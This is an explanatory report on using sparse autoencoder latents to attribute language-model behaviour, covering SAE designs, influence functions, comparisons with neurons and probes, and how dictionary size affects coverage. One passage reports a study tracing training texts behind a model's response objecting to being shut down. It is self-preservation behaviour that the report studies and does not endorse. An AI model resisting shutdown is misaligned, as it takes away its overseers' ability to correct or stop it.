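# Sparse autoencoder latents as units of attribution, and how dictionary size affects them

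## What sparse autoencoders and attribution are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers mostly apply SAEs to language models, where many of the directions track something a person can recognise, such as text in French or the end of a harmful request. Attribution means assigning credit for a model's behaviour to parts of the model or to its training examples. A researcher using both might conclude that a model gave a bad answer because a particular direction was active, and that certain training documents taught the model to activate it.

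### Activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the list. The running total is the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation vector, written $x$, with $d$ entries. $d$ is 768 in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, and several thousand in larger models.

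Layers also contain neurons, single units that each output one number per token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so people turned to SAE latents as units of attribution instead of neurons.

### The equations

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, build the standard SAE from an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns $x$ into $n$ numbers, one for each row $e_i$ of its matrix:

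$$z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\bigr)$$

The SAE subtracts a constant vector $b$ from $x$, takes the dot product of the remainder with every row, adds an offset $c_i$ to each result and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function). Nearly all of the $n$ numbers end up as zero. The decoder matrix has $n$ columns, $d_1$ to $d_n$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of those columns with the constant vector added back:

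$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

A latent consists of encoder row $i$, which detects a pattern, and the matching decoder direction $d_i$, which writes that pattern into the reconstruction. The latent is active on a token when $z_i$ is above zero. If only latents 17 and 402 are active, with values 3 and 0.5, the SAE's reconstruction of that token's activation is $b + 3d_{17} + 0.5d_{402}$.

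Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to reconstruction. The penalty also shrinks the activations that ought to be large. Later designs mostly differ in how they avoid this shrinkage, and so in how they determine which latents are active.

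- Under ReLU, a latent is active whenever its encoder output is positive, and only the penalty keeps that rare.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, $k$ per token on average, and switches to one fixed threshold after training.
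- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it and passes anything above it unchanged.

The choice affects attribution because an inactive latent adds nothing to $\hat{x}$, so it can't receive credit through it. TopK allows the same number of active latents on every token, but in one BatchTopK SAE, Bussmann and colleagues counted one on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

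Two numbers describe the size of an SAE. The dictionary size $n$, or width, is the total number of latents. The sparsity level, $k$ or L0, is the number of latents active on one token, either exactly or on average. These two numbers can vary almost independently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents, and the number active per token only ranged from about 35 to 44.

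The nominal $n$ can overstate how many latents an SAE actually uses, because some are dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures they saw up to 90% of latents die, and they cite an earlier SAE with 34 million latents of which only 12 million were alive. They greatly reduced the problem by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a training term that makes dead latents model whatever the live ones miss. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, 7% were dead. More recently, *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reported that about 1% of 131,072 latents were never active over some 83.5 million tokens. That text was all mathematics, so the inactive latents may be active on other text.

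Reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the active latents fail to reproduce, $x - \hat{x}$. Researchers usually divide the squared error by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a paper on JumpReLU SAEs, calls this ratio the fraction of variance unexplained. Researchers also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the running model and measure how much worse its next-token predictions become. In attribution, the error accounts for a share of the model's behaviour that can't be assigned to any latent.

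### Latents are not features

A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the model itself represents. The literature often uses the words interchangeably. For example, OpenAI's account of how narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave broadly describes SAE latents as "features". But whether a given latent matches any feature has to be tested. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually don't know a trained network's features in advance. An SAE only estimates them, and it can score well while spreading one feature over several latents.

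Training the same SAE twice can produce different latents, which suggests that latents are not simply the model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them when only the random seed differed. The overlap varies, however. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, and when Leask and colleagues compared equal-sized SAEs on GPT-2 Small, 94% of latents had a close counterpart. Their test was looser, though, because several latents could be matched to the same counterpart.

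An accurate description of a latent does not show that the latent reflects computation the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia family of open models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then wrote a description of each sampled latent, and they tested whether the description helped to pick out the tokens on which the latent was active. In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. However, the random networks mostly yielded latents tied to one or a few specific tokens, while in trained networks the latents became less token-bound in later layers, so some latents do reflect learned computation.

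### Two questions about credit

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they give credit to parts of the input, internal components, or training data. It uses "feature attribution" for the first kind, where features are parts of the input such as words or pixels, not SAE latents. This report is concerned with attribution to components and to training data.

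Test attribution means identifying which internal units produced a given response. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use latents as the units and define causal role by ablation. A latent played a causal role in a response if setting the activation along its decoder direction to its average value would make that response less likely. Checking this directly takes a separate run of the model for each latent. They typically work with 2 million latents at OpenAI, so they estimate the effect from gradients instead. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and doesn't show how training produced them.

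Training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples produced a given behaviour in a model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, define it as a score for each training example that measures how much the behaviour would change if that example counted for slightly more or less in training. The behaviour can be any quantity that varies smoothly with the model's weights, such as the probability of one response, the average loss on a test set, or the activation along a latent's direction. The most direct method is to delete the example, retrain the model and measure the change, but this requires one training run per example, which is impractical for a large model.

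### The influence function

An influence function estimates the result of that experiment without running it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the derivation. Suppose the trained weights $\theta^\star$ minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. Add the loss on one example $z_m$ with a small extra weight $\epsilon$, and the minimum moves. Its rate of movement at $\epsilon = 0$ is

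$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star)$$

and the chain rule turns this into an effect on any quantity $f$ of interest:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star)$$

Multiplying by $1/N$ estimates the effect of one more copy of the example; multiplying by $-1/N$ estimates the effect of deleting it.

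Reading the formula from the right, the gradient on the training example, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which that example moves the weights. The Hessian $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, so it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement where the curvature is high and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient on the query, $\nabla_\theta f$, measures how sensitive the behaviour is to changes in the weights, so an example scores high only if it moves the weights in a direction that affects the behaviour. If $f$ is the log-probability of a response, a positive score means that another copy of the example would make the response more likely. If $f$ is the loss on that response, a positive score means the response would become less likely.

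For example, suppose the model is a single number fitted to $N$ data points by least squares, so that $\theta^\star$ is their mean. With a loss of half the squared distance, the Hessian is 1, and the formula predicts that adding a point $y$ shifts the mean by $(y - \theta^\star)/N$. The true shift is $(y - \theta^\star)/(N+1)$, which is almost identical when $N$ is large.

Inverting the Hessian $H$ is much harder for language models. It has one row and one column per weight, so for a model with 52 billion parameters, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied, it would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. $H$ may also have no inverse, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and a large network has no unique minimum anyway. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add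 a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal (damping). This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in the SAE loss.

They approximate the substitute with EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It rests on three steps:

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that the huge matrix breaks into one block per layer.
2. Within a layer, treat the incoming activations as independent of the gradients on the layer's outputs. Each block then factors into two small matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, a block with about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries reduces to two matrices with under 300 million between them.
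3. Keep the eigenvectors of that factored block, but replace its eigenvalues with the variance of the gradients actually measured along each one. This repairs part of the damage from step 2, and inverting the block now only requires dividing by each eigenvalue plus the damping.

The method needs to compute the factors only once. For each query, it multiplies the query gradient by the approximate inverse, then takes the dot product of the result with the gradient of every candidate training example. Grosse and colleagues found the estimates about as accurate as those from an older, far slower iterative method. Kowal and colleagues still used EK-FAC in 2026.

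Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) identifies the training texts that most influenced a response in which a model objected to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, these texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the response, but little else. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared themes with the response, including survival and human-like emotion in machines.

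Grosse and colleagues computed these scores using only the weights of the feed-forward blocks and searched only part of the training corpus. They validated the scores against a local substitute for retraining, which penalises the model for moving far from its current weights and outputs. They left open how well this substitute matches real retraining.

### Which training data?

An SAE has its own training data. Researchers run text through a trained model with its weights frozen and fit the SAE to the resulting activations. "The data behind a latent" can therefore mean the text used to train the model, which shaped the activations, or the text used to train the SAE, which determined the directions in its dictionary. The two datasets may have little in common. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trained SAEs on Qwen3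 models with a sample of the pretraining corpus of a different model, SmolLM2.

The text used to train an SAE affects which latents it learns. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* trained two SAEs on one small chat model, one using web text and the other using chat logs. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The paper then looked for the latents that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The chat SAE's top latent was active at the end of harmful requests. The web SAE's top two responded to formatting tokens, often at the end of the assistant's replies, and to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. With only one SAE per dataset, some of the gap could come from the random seed, but the gap was large, since matching a single chat latent took more than 32 web latents.

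The latents an SAE learns also depend on how much text it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of latents strictly matched it. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspect that text unlike the model's own training data fills the dictionary with artefacts, and propose training the SAE on text that the model generates itself. Their evidence is mixed. On Pythia 2.8B, SAEs trained from two seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on self-generated text and 13% when trained on one instruction dataset. But the Pile, a standard collection of mostly web text, gave slightly more stable latents than self-generated text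 in all five models they compared. On this measure, ordinary web text is probably close enough to what most models learned from.

To compute influence on a latent, Kowal and colleagues hold its direction fixed and differentiate through the model's weights. They then rank the model's training examples by their effect on how strongly that direction is active. This ranking does not show why the dictionary contains the direction, which depends on the SAE's training data. The sample texts that usually accompany a latent do not show this either, because researchers draw them from whatever corpus they choose to run through the model afterwards.

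## Choosing the unit: neurons, latents or other directions

A researcher can attribute a response to neurons, latents, a direction fitted to labelled examples, or a whole layer. The usual argument for latents starts with why neurons are hard to interpret.

### Superposition

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

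$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j$ is its strength, and $m$ is much larger than the number of dimensions. On any one token, almost all the strengths are zero. Because the directions overlap, several features have a component along the same neuron, and the neuron responds to all of them. Such a neuron is polysemantic.

Suppose two neurons hold three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

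$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad f_2 \approx (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad f_3 \approx (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only feature 2 is active, at strength 2, the two neurons have values of about $(-1, 1.73)$. In general, neuron 1 has the value $a_1 - 0.5a_2 - 0.5a_3$, which mixes all three features, so a value of −1 could come from feature 2 at strength 2, feature 3 at strength 2, or both at strength 1.

An SAE whose three latents use these directions can undo the mixing. The dot products of $(-1, 1.73)$ with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so only latent 2 is active, with a value of 2. This is accurate only when few features are active at once. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, their latents each have activations of 0.5 instead of 1.

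This mixing also affects attribution. Suppose the output is $f_2 \cdot x$. On a prompt with feature 2 at strength 2, neuron 1 contributes 0.5 and neuron 2 contributes 1.5. On a prompt with feature 1 at strength 2, neuron 1 contributes −1. If feature-2 prompts are twice as common as feature-1 prompts, neuron 1's average score is zero, even though it affected the output every time. Neither latent's scores cancel in this way, because latent 2 scores 2 on the feature-2 prompts and latent 1 scores −1 on the others.

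Latents have a few practical advantages. Their scores are sparse, so a researcher reads perhaps a few dozen per token instead of thousands. Many latents already have labels. The website Neuronpedia publishes machine-written descriptions of the latents of several open SAEs, along with the texts on which each latent is most active. Each latent is also the same unit on every token of every prompt, so researchers can add or average its scores over a dataset. They can do this with neurons too, but the cancellation described above will affect the totals and averages for polysemantic neurons.

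### Evidence for latents

The first comparisons date from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and separately Cunningham and colleagues, trained SAEs on small language models. Both groups found latents easier to interpret than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia-70M with crowdworkers, who also rated latents as significantly more interpretable. The researchers then examined how many units of each type are needed to account for a behaviour.

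The behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Marks and colleagues estimated how much each unit's value contributed to this preference and kept the units with the largest effects. Such a set of units is a circuit. To test a circuit $C$, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured how much of the preference $m$ survived:

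$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

In circuits made of latents, about 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half of the performance. The comparison somewhat favours latents, because the latent circuits could also include reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector counted as one node.

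Marks and colleagues also used latents to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 latents in Pythia-70M and one of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. After reading the examples for each latent, they set to zero those they judged irrelevant to profession, which were 55 of the latents in Pythia and 43 in Gemma. Then they retrained the final classification layer on the same biased data. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

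| Accuracy (%) | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Latents removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Latents removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Neurons removed | 75.5 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
| Concept vectors, no SAE | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

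The neurons did badly even though Marks and colleagues chose them using the balanced labels, which they didn't use to choose the latents. The neurons that encoded gender also encoded profession. I would put less weight on the gap between latents and other methods, because a classifier that used only each text's similarity to a set of concept vectors came fairly close to the latents on Gemma.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) makes the related criticism that this experiment and two other early successes each study a single example in detail, with baselines of varying rigour.

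### The case for neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. A transformer's feed-forward block, or MLP, expands the residual stream into a longer list of hidden values and applies a nonlinear function to each. A second matrix mixes the results into an output the size of the residual stream. Marks and colleagues called any coordinate of an activation vector a neuron, so in the MLPs they scored coordinates of this mixed output. Arora and colleagues score the hidden values instead. They expect features to align better with these because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, while nothing singles out the coordinates of the output.

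They reran the agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs with eight times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents, but a better attribution method closed that gap.

The original method, integrated gradients, averages a unit's gradient over several points between two inputs, which took ten backward passes here. The replacement, RelP, takes one. It holds attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed at their values on the input, and halves the gradient wherever two computed values are multiplied. A unit's score is its gradient times the change in its activation. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them nearly eliminated the behaviour. RelP helped latents much less.

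Arora and colleagues also traced how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas". They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

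This greatly weakens the claim that circuits need far fewer latents than neurons. It also casts doubt on the neuron row in the classifier experiment, which used the same definition of a neuron. It has less effect on the claim that latents are easier to read, because Bricken and colleagues had compared latents with hidden MLP neurons in 2023, and Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. They propose grouping neurons and describing the groups automatically. However, neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

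### Steering and detection

If a latent represents a concept, it should be active when the concept is present, and amplifying it should make the model write about the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both on Gemma-2 models in *AXBENCH*. For detection, latents had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.695, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DiffMean, a much simpler method, averaged 0.942. It uses as its direction the mean activation on texts with the concept minus the mean on texts without it.

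For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Steering with latents scored 0.165 on average, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

Wu and colleagues caution that inaccurate labels may partly explain the latents' failures. They took each latent's concept from its existing machine-written label, so a latent with a wrong label would fail even if it represented something else well.

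Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that the benchmark used poorly chosen latents. They distinguish latents that track patterns in the input from latents that change the output, and find that few do both. For example, amplifying a latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 that was active on the word "primary" only made the model repeat "school", while amplifying a latent for "hair" in layer 22 led the model to produce a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

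To find latents of the second kind, they amplify each one on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the model becomes more likely to produce the words that the latent's decoder direction promotes. Computing this output score takes one run of the model per latent. The table compares steering results on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
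| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latents, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents, Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter clearly helps, but it explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31, most of the gain appeared without it, so other differences in the set-up must matter. The filter also removes concepts whose latents score badly, while the competing methods were tested on all of them.

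Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags that users had given Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, steering with these latents then worked about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still worse than prompting. Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, which is a little surprising given Arad and colleagues' results. Perhaps a latent that closely matches a human tag is already likely to affect the output.

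These replies show that some latents steer well, but finding them took either labelled data or a direct test of their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents ranked highest by statistical association with the behaviour were not the best ones for steering. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), which studied artificial grammars, found meaningful latents that had no intended effect when changed. For test attribution, a cause suggested by a latent's activity and label therefore needs an intervention to confirm it.

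### DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether latents could help detect harmful requests. They expected latents to do well on unfamiliar data because a probe built from a few meaningful latents should be less able to pick up accidental patterns than a linear probe, which fits a weight to every dimension of the activation.

Researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The test prompts included new jailbreaks and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to put that text in capitals. The linear probe was almost perfect, with an area under the curve above 0.999. The best single latent didn't fit even the training data well. About 20 latents together did, but they performed distinctly worse on the new data.

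Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE's reconstruction lacked some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on it scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than one trained on the original activations, but almost the same on familiar data.

The team gave SAE research a lower priority after these results and similar ones elsewhere. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Subhash and Josh also reported that SAE-based probes did not consistently beat baselines under difficult conditions.

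Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. They also cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting biological misuse. Latents also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks, and it did so well because only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before training the linear probe, so the SAE contributed partly to the probe's score, although they think simpler methods could have found the flaw too.

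Attribution aims to explain a response, which is a different task from detecting a property. A linear probe can detect harmful intent without showing that the model used the probe's direction when it answered. Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, which is closer to attribution.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can also test SAEs on artificial data, where they know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity level. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

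Real features probably differ a lot in frequency. When Korznikov and colleagues made some features much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An attribution could therefore miss a rare cause even when the SAE reconstructs activations fairly well.

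On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with some directions fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.72. So good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

Random directions may be a poor stand-in for a language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) agree in *SynthSAEBench* that most synthetic tests are too small and unrealistic. But they also found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good latents in a larger test they built, which had correlated and hierarchical features.

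Another option is to use a real model on a task that researchers already understand. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) chose sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They used labelled prompts to compute a direction for each name and position, then compared these directions with latents. For some SAEs trained on sentences from the task, using latents to edit the names in the model's activations worked about as well as using the computed directions.

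Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result in *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks, including this one. They swapped part of an activation for its value on another input and checked whether the answer changed as expected. Latents did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled pairs of inputs to learn which directions to swap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported substantial further gains from nonlinear methods in a later competition on the same benchmark, so even the best single direction may not capture everything about a concept.

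### Which unit to use

The choice mostly depends on whether the researcher already knows what to look for.

- Use latents when the cause of a response is unknown and a suitable SAE is available, ideally one trained on similar text. They give a short list of labelled candidates, which the researcher should then test by ablation or steering. If no latent has much effect, the cause may be missing from the dictionary.
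- Use neurons when there is no SAE for the model, or when comparing many training checkpoints would mean training an SAE for each. Score the hidden values inside the MLP, not its outputs, preferably with RelP. Expect to group a few hundred neurons before the result makes sense.
- Use a supervised probe direction when the concept is known and labelled examples exist. It is usually the better detector, and it can also serve as the target of an influence function. Check the examples for accidental differences first, perhaps with latents, and check that changing the activation along the direction changes the response.
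- Use a whole layer to find out where in the model the relevant information is, before asking what it represents. Swapping the full activation leaves no reconstruction error. If the swap has no effect on the response, that layer is a poor place to start looking for latents, although opposing effects within it could have cancelled out.

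## Choosing the number of latents: reconstruction, coverage and cost

A researcher who uses latents as the unit of attribution must also choose a dictionary size. A larger dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately and has latents for rarer concepts, but it takes more compute to train and more work to label and search. Most of what researchers know about this trade-off comes from two 2024 papers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

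### How the error falls

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. They then fitted a single formula to the reconstruction errors:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the fraction of variance unexplained. At a sparsity level of $k = 32$, the formula simplifies to

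$$L(n, 32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

With 131,072 latents, the first term is 0.22 and the total error is about 0.42. With 16.8 million latents, the first term is 0.10 and the total is about 0.30. The remaining 0.20 stays the same at this sparsity level, however many latents are added. The first term also falls slowly. Doubling the dictionary cuts it by only 11%, and halving it takes about 70 times as many latents.

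Raising $k$ reduces the error without requiring a larger dictionary. According to the formula, going from 32 to 128 active latents at $n = 131{,}072$ lowers the error to about 0.34, which would take 2.1 million latents at $k = 32$. However, the researcher then has four times as many active latents to read on each token. Gao and colleagues also found that simple token patterns explained latents best when the dictionary was large and few latents were active. The formula only holds while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions.

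It also describes SAEs trained until the error stops improving. Training their 16-million-latent SAE that far would have taken more compute than Gao and colleagues had, so the 0.30 is an extrapolation. When they replaced GPT-4's original activations with this SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's next-token loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of its compute.

The same SAE preserved 98.2% of performance on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. But zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 10% figure is more useful for attribution because it shows that GPT-4 relies heavily on information that the active latents leave out.

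### What the floor consists of

Gao and colleagues were initially unsure why there should be a floor. They suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly compress, or some other kind of structure.

More recent work suggests that the shape of the activations matters. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the first part of the formula separately at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied a lot by layer. At $k = 50$, the exponent on $n$ was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181 near the depth that Gao and colleagues had studied, but it was lower in the middle and final layers.

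Most of this variation tracked curvature, meaning how far nearby activations depart from a flat plane. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variance in the exponent across layers. An SAE adds up a few fixed directions, so its reconstruction on any one token lies in a flat space, which leaves some error when the set of activations is curved.

Zaher and colleagues tested this on 150 artificial datasets whose curvature and dimension they could vary independently. Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. The SAEs reconstructed exactly flat data almost perfectly.

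The results for Gemma are less certain than those for artificial data because most layers had SAEs of only two sizes. Larger SAEs also had different training budgets, which could explain some of the apparent effect of size. Still, GPT-4's exponent may not apply to other layers or models.

### Reconstruction is only a proxy

Low error doesn't guarantee useful latents, as the tests on artificial data showed. Gao and colleagues give an extreme case, an infinitely large SAE with $k = 1$. It could reconstruct every possible activation by giving each its own latent, but those latents would reveal nothing about structure.

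They therefore tested the latents in other ways. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. On GPT-2 Small, larger dictionaries generally contained better predictors. Ablating one latent tended to affect fewer of the model's output tokens when the dictionary was larger. Both results favour a large $n$, although the classification test assumes the chosen tasks correspond to features the model has.

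### Finding rare concepts

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The last column below is calculated from the first two.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents |
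|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

They then tested which concepts had their own latent. For each concept, they ran a phrase naming it through the model and took the five latents most active on the phrase's last token. Claude described each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

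Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. If an output depended on a borough without a latent, an attribution might therefore credit latents for London or local government, or miss the borough altogether.

Frequency explained most of these gaps. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that frequency is a little less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to have the same chance of including a concept that occurs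 once in a billion tokens.

The rule concerns dedicated latents. A dictionary without a dedicated latent for New York City could still represent the city through two general latents, one for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State. The reconstruction would then contain the information, but an attribution would divide the credit between the two latents.

Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the frequency that mattered was in Claude's training data or the SAEs', because the two datasets were similar. This distinction matters for training-data attribution, since a latent could be missing because the language model rarely saw the concept or because only the SAE rarely saw it.

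Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small to contain every feature. They expected that finding all features in all layers with their methods would take more compute than training the language model.

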